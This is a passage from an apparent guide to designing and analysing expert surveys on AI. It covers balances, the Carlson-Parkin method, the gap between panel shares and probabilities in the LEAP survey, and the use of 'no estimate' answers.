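| Lawyers | 10 | 23 | 45 | 23 | 13 | 38 | 43 | 6 |
| Software engineers | 24 | 48 | 11 | 16 | 27 | 50 | 18 | 3 |
| Cashiers | 2 | 73 | 13 | 13 | 3 | 73 | 20 | 2 |
| Factory workers | 4 | 67 | 15 | 13 | 9 | 60 | 25 | 5 |
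| Medical doctors | 7 | 28 | 44 | 21 | 13 | 18 | 63 | 5 |
| Teachers | 5 | 43 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 31 | 53 | 4 |
| Journalists | 5 | 59 | 17 | 19 | 6 | 60 | 29 | 6 |
| Truck drivers | 5 | 33 | 42 | 21 | 6 | 62 | 27 | 5 |
| Musicians | 5 | 45 | 30 | 20 | 9 | 35 | 50 | 6 |
| Mental health therapists | 12 | 29 | 32 | 26 | 27 | 27 | 40 | 6 |

Directional answers are quite good at showing large differences between groups. For example, 62 percent of experts but only 33 percent of the public expect fewer jobs for truck drivers. Both groups saw the same question, so its wording is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The public also chose "not sure" more often on every item. For truck drivers, this accounts for about half of the gap, and the rest comes from the larger share of the public who expect little difference.

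The questions are less useful as forecasts. Pew doesn't say how many jobs would count as "much difference", and over 20 years people could reasonably set the threshold at 2 percent or 20 percent. The phrase "lead to" also makes this a question about cause, which no official statistic will settle. If the number of lawyers grows by 5 percent but would have grown by 15 percent without AI, AI has led to fewer jobs for lawyers even though there are more lawyers.

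Pew Research Center (2026) repeated the question about all jobs in June 2026 with 3,488 US adults. The share expecting fewer jobs had risen from 64 to 71 percent. "Not much difference" had fallen from 14 to 10 percent and "not sure" from 16 to 14, while "more jobs" stayed at 5. Because Pew published all four shares, readers can see which answers declined as "fewer jobs" rose. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks down only the "fewer jobs" answer by age. Among adults under 30 it rose from 61 to 73 percent, but readers can't tell whether "not sure" or "not much difference" fell in that group.

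### Business surveys and the balance

Economists have used such questions for much longer. Pesaran and Weale (2005), in *Survey Expectations*, trace them to a consumer survey that the US Department of Agriculture carried out in 1944. It developed into the University of Michigan's consumer survey, which asks people whether they expect to be better or worse off. In 1948, the ifo Institute began asking German manufacturers about their expected output and prices, and the Confederation of British Industry began surveying British manufacturers in 1958. Japan and the European Union have similar business surveys.

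These surveys ask for a direction rather than a number mainly because busy people will answer that kind of question. Pesaran and Weale add that a more precise answer isn't necessarily a more accurate one. When the journalist Joseph Livingston started surveying economists in 1946, he asked for numbers, presumably because economists were used to giving them.

The usual summary of directional answers is the balance, the percentage answering "higher" minus the percentage answering "lower". In an invented sample of 100 AI safety researchers who answer the incident question, 48 choose "higher", 24 "about the same", 8 "lower" and 20 "no estimate". Excluding the "no estimate" answers for now, the shares among the other 80 are 60, 30 and 10 percent, so the balance is +50.

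Some organisations publish the same information on another scale. The World Economic Survey gives 9 points for "higher", 5 for "about the same" and 1 for "lower", and publishes the average. The invented sample would score 7. A score of 5 corresponds to a balance of zero, and each 25-point change in the balance moves the score by one point.

A balance doesn't measure how large a change people expect. Pesaran and Weale explain that it is proportional to the average expected change only if the typical expected rise and fall are equally large and stay that way. If everyone who answers "higher" expects a 30 percent rise, everyone who answers "lower" expects a 30 percent fall and the rest expect no change, a balance of +50 means an average expected rise of 15 percent. If the expected rises and falls are 60 percent, the same balance means an average expected rise of 30 percent.

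S&P Global reports AI's effect on the number of employees at businesses as a balance, which is the share of respondents reporting higher employee counts because of AI minus the share reporting lower ones. The balance was -5 points for the past year and -2 for 2026, which S&P Global describes as a "marginal decline forecast". A balance of -2 doesn't mean that employment will fall by 2 percent, or even that it will fall. If 10 percent of firms expected to cut a few jobs each and 8 percent expected to hire thousands, the balance would be -2 while total employment rose.

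The balance also doesn't show how much respondents disagree. Among Pew's experts, the balances for therapists and medical doctors were similar, at zero and -5. But 54 percent expected AI to change the number of therapist jobs and were evenly split on the direction, while 63 percent expected little difference for doctors. A report should therefore give all the shares next to the balance.

### Turning shares into an average: the Carlson-Parkin method

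In 1975 the economists Carlson and Parkin published the most widely used method for converting directional answers into an average expected change. Its two main assumptions are that the changes people expect follow a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, and that everyone uses the same threshold, d, to choose an answer. People answer "higher" if they expect a change above +d, "lower" if they expect one below -d, and "same" if they expect one in between.

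Let F be the share answering "lower" and R the share answering "higher". Spread means the standard deviation, and about two thirds of a normal distribution lies within one spread of the mean. The inverse normal of a share is the point on a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread 1 that has this share of the distribution below it. It is 0 for 50 percent and -1.28 for 10 percent.

The share F lies below -d, and the share 1 - R lies below +d. Measured in spreads from the mean, these two limits are:

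a = inverse normal of F = (-d - mean) / spread

b = inverse normal of (1 - R) = (d - mean) / spread

Subtracting the first line from the second removes the mean:

b - a = 2d / spread, so spread = 2d / (b - a)

Adding the two lines removes d:

a + b = -2 × mean / spread, so mean = -spread × (a + b) / 2

Putting the formula for the spread into the last line gives:

mean = -d(a + b) / (b - a)

In the invented sample, F is 10 percent, so a is -1.28. R is 60 percent, so b is the inverse normal of 40 percent, which is -0.25. The mean is then 1.49 times d, and the spread is 1.95 times d.

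| Same-band | Implied average change | Implied spread | Average as a 2027 count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | +7.5 percent | 9.7 percent | 389 |
| 10 percent | +14.9 percent | 19.5 percent | 416 |
| 20 percent | +29.9 percent | 38.9 percent | 470 |

All three rows come from the same 80 answers. Doubling the same-band doubles the implied average, because the answers only measure the expected change relative to the band. If the questionnaire didn't state a band, an analyst who reports "+15 percent" has guessed that respondents used 10 percent and multiplied that guess by 1.49. The method implies that about 78 percent of the 80 respondents expect at least some increase, whatever the value of d.

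The calculation also works in reverse. If the expected changes have an average of 15 percent and a spread of 19.5, about 70 percent of people would answer "higher" with a 5 percent band, 60 percent with a 10 percent band, and only 40 percent with a 20 percent band. A designer could therefore make a majority for "higher" appear or disappear by changing the band, without changing anyone's opinion.

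Carlson and Parkin estimated the band from past data by choosing the value that made people's expectations correct on average over the whole period. Henzel and Wollmershäuser tried this on the World Economic Survey for 1991 to 2004 and got a band of 0.27 percentage points for Germany and 0.72 for Japan. For France, the UK and the US the band came out negative, which makes no sense. In the early 1990s, for example, experts on the US kept predicting higher inflation while inflation fell, and only reversing their forecasts could make them correct on average. The Italian result was 0.65, but it changed to -8.19 when they left out a single survey. The method would be even harder to apply to AI incidents, since a designer would need many past rounds of the same survey to compare with the yearly counts. Stating the band in the question is much simpler.

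Some respondents will ignore a stated band. In *Quantifying survey expectations*, Lahiri and Zhao (2015) compared directional and numeric answers from households in the Michigan survey and found strong evidence that the band differed between people, changed over time and was not symmetric. Those answers were about prices rather than AI safety. Respondents who see the limits printed next to each option should be more consistent, but probably not perfectly so.

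The normal distribution is a poor assumption for incident counts, because a count can't fall by more than 100 percent but can easily triple. Suppose the 48 researchers who answered "higher" all expect the recent growth to continue, to about 870 incidents in 2027, a rise of 140 percent. Suppose also that the 24 who answered "same" expect no change and the 8 who answered "lower" expect a fall of 20 percent. The true average is then +82 percent, but the method still gives +15 percent because it uses only the share of researchers who gave each answer.

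Small or lopsided samples cause further problems. If four of the 80 moved from "about the same" to "higher", the implied average would rise from 15 to 19 percent. If nobody answers "lower", as could easily happen with incident counts, a becomes minus infinity and the formula fails. Henzel and Wollmershäuser therefore move a tiny share, 1 / (2n + 1) for n respondents, from the opposite category into the empty one. With this correction, the average can rise when someone switches from "higher" to "lower". For example, with 72 "higher", 8 "about the same" and no "lower", the corrected average is about +30 percent for a 10 percent band. If one person then makes that switch, it rises to +34 percent, because that one answer implies much wider disagreement under this method.

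For these reasons, the implied average is best treated as a rough illustration. A designer who needs an average is better off asking for numbers. The method is more useful for old surveys that recorded only directions, or for checking whether a small change in expectations could explain a change in the balance.

### Why 100 percent "higher" can mean a 51 percent chance

The implied spread measures how much people disagree with one another. Neither it nor the shares show how sure any one person is. Manski (2017), in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, reviews research that asks people for probabilities instead. He argues against categorical questions because an unsure person has to turn a probability into a word, and the word doesn't show what the probability was.

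Suppose each of 100 researchers thinks there is a 51 percent chance that the 2027 count will be 399 or more. Carlson and Parkin assumed that people answer according to the median of their own beliefs. Under that assumption, all 100 tick "higher", because each researcher's median is just inside the "higher" range. They would give the same answer if they were 99 percent sure. Whoever runs the survey can truthfully report that 100 percent of researchers expect more recorded incidents, although each of them thinks there is a 49 percent chance of being wrong.

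A share of respondents is therefore not a probability. In the invented sample, 60 percent of those who gave a direction answered "higher". If each of them thinks "higher" is at least 50 percent likely and each of the others thinks it is at most 50 percent likely, the average probability could be anywhere from 30 to 80 percent. For example, it would be about 35 percent if the first group all said 51 percent and the second all said 10 percent, and 75 percent if they said 95 percent and 45 percent.

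Changes in shares can mislead in the same way. If everyone's probability moved from 49 to 51 percent, the share answering "higher" would jump from 0 to 100 percent. Real groups are more varied, but the rise in Pew's "fewer jobs" answer from 64 to 71 percent could still come from a small change among people who were close to the middle. The 71 percent figure also doesn't mean that Americans now see a 71 percent chance of fewer jobs.

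The mistake is easy to make when a survey compares expectations with outcomes. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that in 2025, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of employees at their organization over the next year. In 2026, only 14 percent reported a reduction. McKinsey concludes that the earlier respondents overestimated AI's effect, which may well be right. But with three possible outcomes, a reduction can be the most likely one with a probability of just over a third. If the 32 percent all gave a reduction that probability, the other respondents gave it almost no chance, and everyone judged the odds perfectly, about 11 percent of organizations would have made cuts. In the 2026 survey, 39 percent expected a reduction over the following year, 43 percent little or no change and 10 percent an increase. By the same reasoning, cuts at only 13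 percent of organizations would not prove these respondents wrong. To find out whether they were, McKinsey would have to ask each respondent how likely a reduction is.

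## Offering three scenarios instead of three directions

A directional question needs a quantity that can go up or down. The AI Incident Database provides one for incidents, but nobody publishes an agreed measure of general AI progress. A designer can instead describe three possible futures and ask which one respondents expect. LEAP did this in its first wave, in the summer of 2025, with scenarios for slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute then misreported the answers, and the public argument that followed shows what can go wrong with such questions.

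### Several developments in each option

The answer "higher" refers to one number, so anyone who expects 450 incidents for 2027 agrees with all of it. A scenario combines several developments, and a respondent may agree with only some of them. LEAP's scenarios describe what AI can do in about nine areas. The table condenses seven of these areas from the full text in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

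| Area | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but breakthroughs still come from human-run labs | Automated labs with human assistants make fast but incremental advances | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all of those that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
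| Customer service | AI resolves most complaints | AI can replace nearly the whole team | No human does better |
| Fiction | Decent short stories; novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that need only normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Music | A song as good as a typical major-label release | A song as good as the labels' best | An album good enough for the top Grammy |
| Cars | None can drive everywhere | Robotaxis go anywhere a human driver can | Robotaxis are also 99.9 percent safer than human drivers |
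| Household robots | Slowly load dishwashers in some homes, with occasional help | Do it in any US home as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing too |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. A capability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more.

If each of the nine areas could turn out slow, moderate or rapid independently of the others, there would be 19,683 combinations, but the scenarios describe only three. Many combinations are unlikely, but some panelists expected a mixture. One predicted rapid progress in most areas but closer to moderate progress in robotics. Another thought the moderate scenario was achievable with existing technology, apart from "the robot part". Software may well progress faster than the other areas. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in May 2026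 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model completed software tasks that take human experts about three hours, with an 80 percent success rate. The software part of the slow scenario was therefore on course to arrive years before 2030, regardless of progress in household robots.

The institute anticipated this problem and told respondents that they might expect slow progress in some capabilities and faster progress in others, and should look for the best overall match. This gives everyone an option to choose, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give each area. A roboticist and a novelist could agree on every row of the table and still choose different scenarios if they weighted the areas differently, and the data wouldn't show that they agreed.

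### The question and its answers

The wording was "At the end of 2030, what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress "as best matching the general level of AI progress?" Respondents therefore had to forecast other people's opinions. In December 2030 the institute will ask the panel, or a similar mix of experts, which scenario best matches AI capabilities. It will then judge the forecasts' accuracy by the share of people who chose each scenario.

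On average, experts answered 28 percent for slow progress and 23 percent for rapid progress, which leaves 49 percent for moderate progress. For rapid progress, superforecasters answered 14 percent and the public 26 percent.

The instructions may have added to the confusion. Just before the scenarios, the institute told respondents to select the one that "you feel best represents your views", but the question required them to give three percentages about the opinions of a panel five years later.

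### The first objection: no place for stagnation

The institute released its report on 10 November 2025. Within days, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress. She described it as nearly artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Respondents had no option for a future in which progress stalls. She was concerned about anchoring, people's tendency to adjust their answers to what a question shows them. If the slowest option includes robots that load dishwashers, respondents may take that as the least progress that could reasonably happen.

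She later cited a Metaculus forecast as evidence that the slow scenario was too ambitious. The median forecast for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the robots in the slow scenario need a consistent environment and occasional human guidance.

Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that "best matching" covers futures below the slow scenario and above the rapid one. He argued that adding scenarios would make the survey more tiring and so lower the quality of answers, and that other LEAP questions allowed for very low progress. He added that some panelists held the opposite view to Bouchard's, that the slow scenario had already happened. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, said that experts gave the slow scenario only 28 percent, which suggested to him that most of them did not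 think it would be hard to reach. He accepted that the institute could have offered an option for progress slower than all three scenarios.

Bouchard answered that if 95 percent had gone to the slow scenario, someone could also have argued that the wording had not swayed respondents. She is right that one version of a question can't show how much its wording matters. To measure that, the institute would have to give a random half of the panel a version with a lower option and compare the answers.

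Murphy is also right about "best matching", but this means the 28 percent covers both a world in which AI stalls in 2025 and one in which it does half of all day-long freelance software jobs, and readers can't separate the two. The report's original summary made this worse by saying that progress in the slow scenario will "plateau at close-to-current levels", which fairly describes the option Bouchard missed but not the one respondents read.

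### The second objection: shares reported as probabilities

The original report also stated that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. On 20 November, Bouchard also objected that the institute had asked for shares of a panel, not probabilities. If an election forecast gives a candidate 55 percent of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning might be 70 or 90 percent rather than 55.

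Murphy at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities, though he agreed to add the words "best matching". David Mathers, who had taken part as a forecaster and had cited the result in an argument with Bouchard, then admitted that he had misread the question as being about the chance that a scenario would be the panel's most common choice. By 2 December the institute had changed the report. The new wording is that the average expert thinks 23 percent of LEAP panelists will say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

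A few days later a pseudonymous writer, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, distinguished three questions that the institute had mixed up:

- How likely is rapid progress? The main text of the report presented the answers this way.
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice? A footnote came close to this version.
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"? The institute actually asked this.

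The first and third questions are related by a simple formula. Let P be the chance that progress is rapid, A the share of panelists who will choose "rapid" if it is, and B the share who will choose it if it isn't. Then:

expected share = P × A + (1 - P) × B

Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 23 percent chance. She expects 90 percent of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent to choose it even if it doesn't. Her expected share is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 percent. If the institute reported this share as her probability of rapid progress, it would overstate her belief by more than half.

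The calculation also works in reverse. With the same A and B, an expected share of 23 percent implies only a 4 percent chance of rapid progress. If A is 70 percent and B is zero, the same share implies a 33 percent chance. The LEAP average of 23 percent is compatible with all of these beliefs. The expected share is sure to equal the probability only if the whole panel will recognise rapid progress when it happens and nobody will think it has happened when it hasn't.

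Even the expected share is the right answer only under some scoring rules. Bouchard's example was a volcano with a 51 percent chance of erupting by 2050. If someone asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that it has erupted, the true figure will be close to either 100 or zero. A forecaster who wants the smallest average error should answer 100. If the scoring squares the errors, so that large misses count much more, she should answer 51. According to titotal, LEAP uses squared errors, but few people would work this out during a long survey. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and nothing at the end reminded respondents what to estimate.

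This question was one of 18, so it would be unfair to judge the whole report by it. Ezra Karger of the institute said that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted this, but noted that few of the questions were about AI progress in general and that people tend to quote single findings.

### Two forecasters who both answer 60 percent

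Suppose two forecasters both answer 60 percent for the rapid scenario. The first thinks the evidence in 2030 will be so clear that everyone on the panel will agree. She sees a 60 percent chance that they all choose "rapid" and a 40 percent chance that none do. The second is sure that the panel will split, with 60 percent choosing "rapid" and 40 percent "moderate".

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
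|---|---|---|
| Expected share choosing "rapid" | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| Chance that "rapid" is the most common choice | 60 percent | 100 percent |
| Chance that at least 90 percent choose "rapid" | 60 percent | 0 percent |
| Error in the 60 percent answer | 40 or 60 points | None |

The first forecaster is very unsure about AI, but the second may not be unsure at all. He may expect progress to fall between the two scenarios, or he may expect clearly rapid progress and think that 40 percent of experts will refuse to admit it. A 60 percent answer doesn't show which of these people gave it, although they might want very different policies.

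The institute could tell the two forecasters apart by also asking for the chance that "rapid" will be the most common choice. The first would answer 60 percent and the second 100 percent.

### Why ask what a panel will decide

The institute brought in a panel because it wants to find out which groups forecast well, and for that it needs a resolution rule. When no statistic can settle a question, a panel's vote can settle it for scoring, even if the panel is wrong. The resolution council for spending on AI training works the same way.

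Karger also argued that even if Bob is so stubborn that he will call progress rapid whatever happens, his prediction of what his peers will say can still be useful, and the institute can reward him for accuracy. A commenter on titotal's post added that asking about other people's views can encourage honest answers when respondents might be embarrassed to give their own. titotal replied that one question still can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Someone who thinks the panel will answer at random gives the same number as someone who trusts it but is unsure about AI.

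In the same wave, the institute used the opposite approach for AI's effect on society by 2040. Respondents gave a probability for each of six levels, from a "technology of the month", such as a leading brand of windshield wipers, to an event as important as the rise of humans. The institute told them it would never resolve the question because it was too subjective, and offered prizes for thoughtful explanations instead. The answers can't be scored, but they are still probabilities, and the lowest level is low enough for almost any sceptic. They can also show changes in opinion. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in April and May 2026, the average level that experts expected had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 on a scale from 5 to 10.

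That later survey also had a better question about a panel's judgment. The institute asked experts for the probability that, before 2100, more than 50 percent of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80 percent. This is a proper probability because the event either happens or doesn't. Their answers still depend partly on how much they trust the panel.

### The economists' version

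*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same three scenarios in a survey run from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. As in LEAP, respondents considered which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match in 2030, but this time they gave probabilities. The wording was explicit in a follow-up about a large government programme to speed up AI, where respondents gave the probability that each scenario would be "the most commonly selected option" if the US adopted the programme. This is the second of titotal's three questions.

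| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

This wording is an improvement, though it asks about AI indirectly, through a panel's judgment. If a respondent gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance and thinks the panel has a 10 percent chance of getting it wrong either way, she should answer about 28 percent. Her answer is higher because she thinks progress probably won't be rapid, which makes the panel more likely to choose "rapid" wrongly than to miss it. The paper's summary leaves out the panel and states that the average economist gives moderate or rapid progress a 61.4 percent probability. If the economists trusted the panel, the difference is small.

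The gap between the economists' 14 percent and the 23 percent from LEAP's experts does not mean that economists are more sceptical, because one number is a probability and the other is an expected share.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues also needed probabilities to check whether respondents' forecasts of economic growth under each scenario were consistent with their overall growth forecasts. A respondent who expects growth of 4 percent if progress is rapid and 2 percent otherwise, and who gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance, should forecast about 2.5 percent overall. If the researchers instead used her expected panel share of 36 percent as the weight, they would get 2.7 percent and might wrongly tell her that her answers were inconsistent.

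### Writing a better scenario question

The options should include one for little or no change. Murphy's concern about length is reasonable, but this option could be a single sentence. It should refer to a measured result, not just to "today", because panelists disagreed about what AI could already do. In the same LEAP wave, respondents to another question saw that the best AI model had solved 19 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. The low option could have described a world in which that score had barely changed.

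Every possible future should also fit exactly one option. In LEAP's scenarios, an AI that does nearly all one-day software jobs but few five-day jobs falls between slow and moderate. The designer can fix this by letting a single area decide the answer, setting limits that leave no gaps or overlaps between options, and labeling the rest as illustration. The question then works much like a directional one with a stated same-band. If the other areas matter, the designer can ask about each separately, though this makes the survey longer. Bundling outcomes is particularly risky in questions about safety. Someone who expects more but milder incidents in 2027 would fit neither a "safer" scenario with fewer and milder incidents nor a "less safe" one with more and worse incidents.

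For the question wording, titotal suggests asking first how likely each level of progress is, then how likely each scenario is to be the panel's most common choice. A third question would be what share of the panel will agree with the respondent if progress turns out to be rapid. Only the second and third can be scored, but the first records what people believe. The first two are probably enough for a short survey.

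Finally, the report should describe results in the terms of the question that respondents answered. "The average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the best match" is accurate. A designer who wants to publish the shorter "a 23 percent chance of rapid progress" should ask respondents for that probability.

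## Offering a no-estimate answer and analysing it

The formats described so far work only if respondents have an expectation to report. In the invented sample, 20 of the 100 researchers chose "no estimate" for the AI Incident Database's 2027 total. The balance of +50 and the implied average rise of 15 percent both exclude them. Whether that is reasonable depends on what they meant by "no estimate".

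### Five reasons for giving no estimate

| Reason | What the researcher might think | Could another question get a forecast from her? |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge | "I have never looked at incident counts." | Perhaps, if the form showed her the past totals |
| Unclear question | "If one faulty model harms people at 50 companies, is that one incident or 50?" | Yes, with a better definition |
| Balanced reasons | "Wider use will raise the count and better safeguards will lower it." | Yes, by asking for probabilities |
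| Unwillingness to make the effort | "I could work this out, but not today." | Probably, with a shorter questionnaire |
| No defensible estimate exists | "Nobody can forecast this." | Only if she is willing to guess |

Some people give no estimate because the question is unclear. Vasco Grilo, for example, could not answer the CaML polls because their terms were too loose. Others may answer an unclear question anyway. The 2023 ESPAI included a question about how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much funding, computing power and so on. Grace and colleagues found many more answers of 0 and 100 percent than they expected. They suspect that some of these answers, which look like firm opinions in the data, came from respondents who misunderstood the question.

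The belief that no defensible estimate exists is common in debates about catastrophe. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet surveyed 50 researchers and experts on the risk that AI causes "the end of humanity", defined as advanced AI causing human extinction before 2050, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. The Swedish news site Omni summarizes the answers in *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk at 60 to 80 percent. Other respondents called it low and the evidence for it very weak, and some said that far too little is known to make an estimate.

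The question had a definition and an end date, so vague wording probably doesn't explain these refusals. Counting the people who refused as unworried would also be a mistake, because someone who thinks nobody can estimate the risk also thinks nobody can show it to be small.

Some people who give numbers have similar doubts. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who often warns about AI, calls such probabilities "a wild guess" in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), an answer of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. So one researcher may enter 10 percent while another with the same doubts chooses "no estimate", because they disagree about whether a guess is worth recording.

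AI Impacts thinks it is worth asking researchers for guesses, even rough ones. One of its reasons is that people used to assume that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and researchers' guesses showed that this was wrong. This is a good argument for asking for guesses, but a weaker one for leaving out a no-estimate answer. If a large share of experts had said that the risk can't be estimated, that would also have surprised anyone who assumed that experts were confident of safety.

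### How "about the same" and "50 percent" absorb missing estimates

"About the same" and "50 percent" are both estimates, so neither means "I have no idea". With a same-band of 10 percent, "about the same" is a forecast of a count between 326 and 398, and a count of 450 would prove it wrong. "50 percent" answers a different question, such as "What is the chance that the count will be 399 or more?", and means that the respondent thinks this is as likely as not.

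Three hypothetical researchers receive the survey. The first, a former database editor, thinks the review team is already working at full capacity. She gives a 90 percent chance to a count within the band and 5 percent to each side, so she should answer "about the same" to the directional question and 5 percent to the probability question. The second, a policy researcher, expects either a surge in incidents involving AI agents or a funding crisis at the database. He gives 50 percent to "higher", 45 percent to "lower" and only 5 percent to "about the same". He should answer 50 percent to the probability question, but "about the same" would describe his expectations worst. The third, a roboticist, has never heard of the database and has no view.

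If the form doesn't offer "no estimate", the roboticist may tick "about the same" because it seems the safest option, which gives her the same answer as the former editor. If the form asks for a probability, she may type 50, the same answer as the policy researcher. Experts may be especially tempted to do this, since people who feel they ought to have an opinion can use the middle option to avoid admitting they have none.

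Suppose the form in the running example had not offered "no estimate", and the 20 people who chose it had instead ticked "higher" (5), "about the same" (12) or "lower" (3). The results would be 53 percent "higher", 36 percent "about the same" and 11 percent "lower". Someone reporting them would say that more than a third of researchers expect little change, although only 24 of the 100 do. The balance would fall from +50 to +42. With a 10 percent band, the average rise implied by the Carlson-Parkin method would fall from 15 to 11 percent.

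Psychologists have studied the use of "50 percent" to mean "no idea" in questions about health. Several surveys in the 1990s asked people for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer or from smoking, and suspiciously many answered 50. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, report two studies of this "blip", which appeared when people could write any number but vanished when the form offered a scale with marked response options. They conclude that some people write 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", an everyday way of saying they have no idea. *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability* (2000) similarly describes people who write 50 because they are thinking of the phrase and don't mean a probability of 50 percent.

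A few such answers can distort a survey about rare events. If 90 people put the chance of a catastrophe at 5 percent and 10 people with no idea write 50, the mean rises from 5 percent to 9.5, while the median stays at 5. The reported means for ESPAI's extinction question are much higher than the medians. This may be partly because some people wrote 50 percent without having an estimate, though those answers may also be sincere. AI Impacts reasonably argues that people who write 10 or 50 percent are unlikely to mean a minuscule number, but someone who writes 50 could still have no number in mind.

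Such answers are difficult to correct afterwards. *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) discusses redistributing the excess answers of 50 percent over other values. Suppose 22 of 100 researchers answer 50, while 6 answer 40 and 8 answer 60. If about 7 would answer 50 based on their true beliefs, about 15 of the 22 answers are excess. The data don't show which 15, so an analyst who moves them has to assume what these people would have said if they had a view. An explicit scale or a no-estimate answer is better because it deals with the problem before the data are collected.

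### Does the option remove guesses or excuse people from thinking?

Survey researchers have argued for more than 40 years about whether to offer a "don't know" option. Supporters say it takes pressure off people who have no opinion and would otherwise invent one. Opponents say it lets people who do have an opinion avoid the work of finding the right answer. Psychologists call this satisficing, which means thinking only as much as a passable answer requires.

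In the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser began testing the effect of a "don't know" option by comparing questions with and without it. They found many "floaters", people who choose "don't know" when a question offers it and give an opinion when it doesn't. The dispute over whether to offer the option is about these people. Schuman and Presser concluded in 1979 that researchers' understanding of floaters was still "rudimentary", according to Elkjær and Wlezien's *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024).

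The most influential evidence against offering a no-opinion option comes from *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002), which analysed nine experiments in three household surveys. If the option removes invented opinions, the remaining answers should be better. Krosnick and colleagues found that it reduced the number of answers without improving their quality, and that it appealed most to the respondents with the least education. In their view, satisficing would produce this pattern, since answering such questions takes these respondents more effort.

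In *No-Opinion Filters and Attitude Measurement Reliability*, McClendon and Alwin (1993) tested whether filtered questions, which screen out people without an opinion, make the remaining answers more reliable by removing empty ones. They used split ballots in two telephone surveys in the Akron, Ohio, area, giving only some respondents the filtered questions. The experiments did not show that filtering improved reliability.

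Many polling organisations followed this advice and stopped offering "don't know". But the interviews that Krosnick and colleagues studied took place around 1990, in person or by telephone. Respondents in such interviews can say "I don't know" even if it isn't offered, whereas on a web form without the option they can only leave the question blank.

Elkjær and Wlezien tested whether people skip questions when "don't know" isn't offered. They asked 4,810 US adults from an online panel whether they supported or opposed eight policies. A random half also saw a "don't know" option below the other two. Everyone knew that they could skip questions. The group without the option skipped 10 of 19,240 questions, or 0.05 percent. The group with the option chose "don't know" or left the question blank 2,868 times out of 19,240, or 15 percent. Letting people skip questions is therefore no substitute for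 offering "don't know", at least in paid online panels.

The share of participants who chose "don't know" also varied with the subject. It was 38.5 percent for the estate tax, 20 percent for capital gains tax, and about 6 to 13 percent for the other six policies. One participant answered "don't know" on the estate tax and later got the same question without that option. In a message to the researchers, this person called the second answer "forced and therefore invalid".

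The other results partly support each side. Among those who expressed a view, offering the option changed the balance between support and opposition by only about one percentage point on average, which could easily be chance. This fits the view of Krosnick and colleagues. But people who gave an opinion were more confident in it when the option was offered, particularly on the estate tax, which suggests that the option removed some guesses.

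Elkjær and Wlezien tested political knowledge with five factual questions and found that the effects were also larger among people who knew little. Among people with at most one right answer, opinion on the estate tax was split almost evenly when the form didn't offer "don't know", as random guessing would produce. When the form did offer it, only 39 percent of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. People with four or five right answers gave nearly the same opinions either way, although the option still raised their rate of non-answers by about 10 points. Some of them presumably had a view but chose "don't know" because it was easier.

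Both explanations are therefore probably right about some floaters. Which one fits more of them depends on how much respondents know about the subject, and even an excellent AI researcher may know very little about incident counts. A policy preference formed on the spot is still a preference, but a regulator who plans around an expert's numeric forecast needs to know whether the expert made it up while answering.

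A survey about AI safety trends should therefore usually offer a no-estimate answer, but try to discourage respondents from using it as a shortcut. Probably only a modest share of experts would choose it, since at most 10 percent of Pew's AI experts chose "not sure" on any of the questions about jobs. Leaving it out makes more sense if the survey is meant to collect quick impressions and the wording makes that clear, for example by asking for "your best guess, however rough".

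### What blank answers and "don't know" mean in AI surveys

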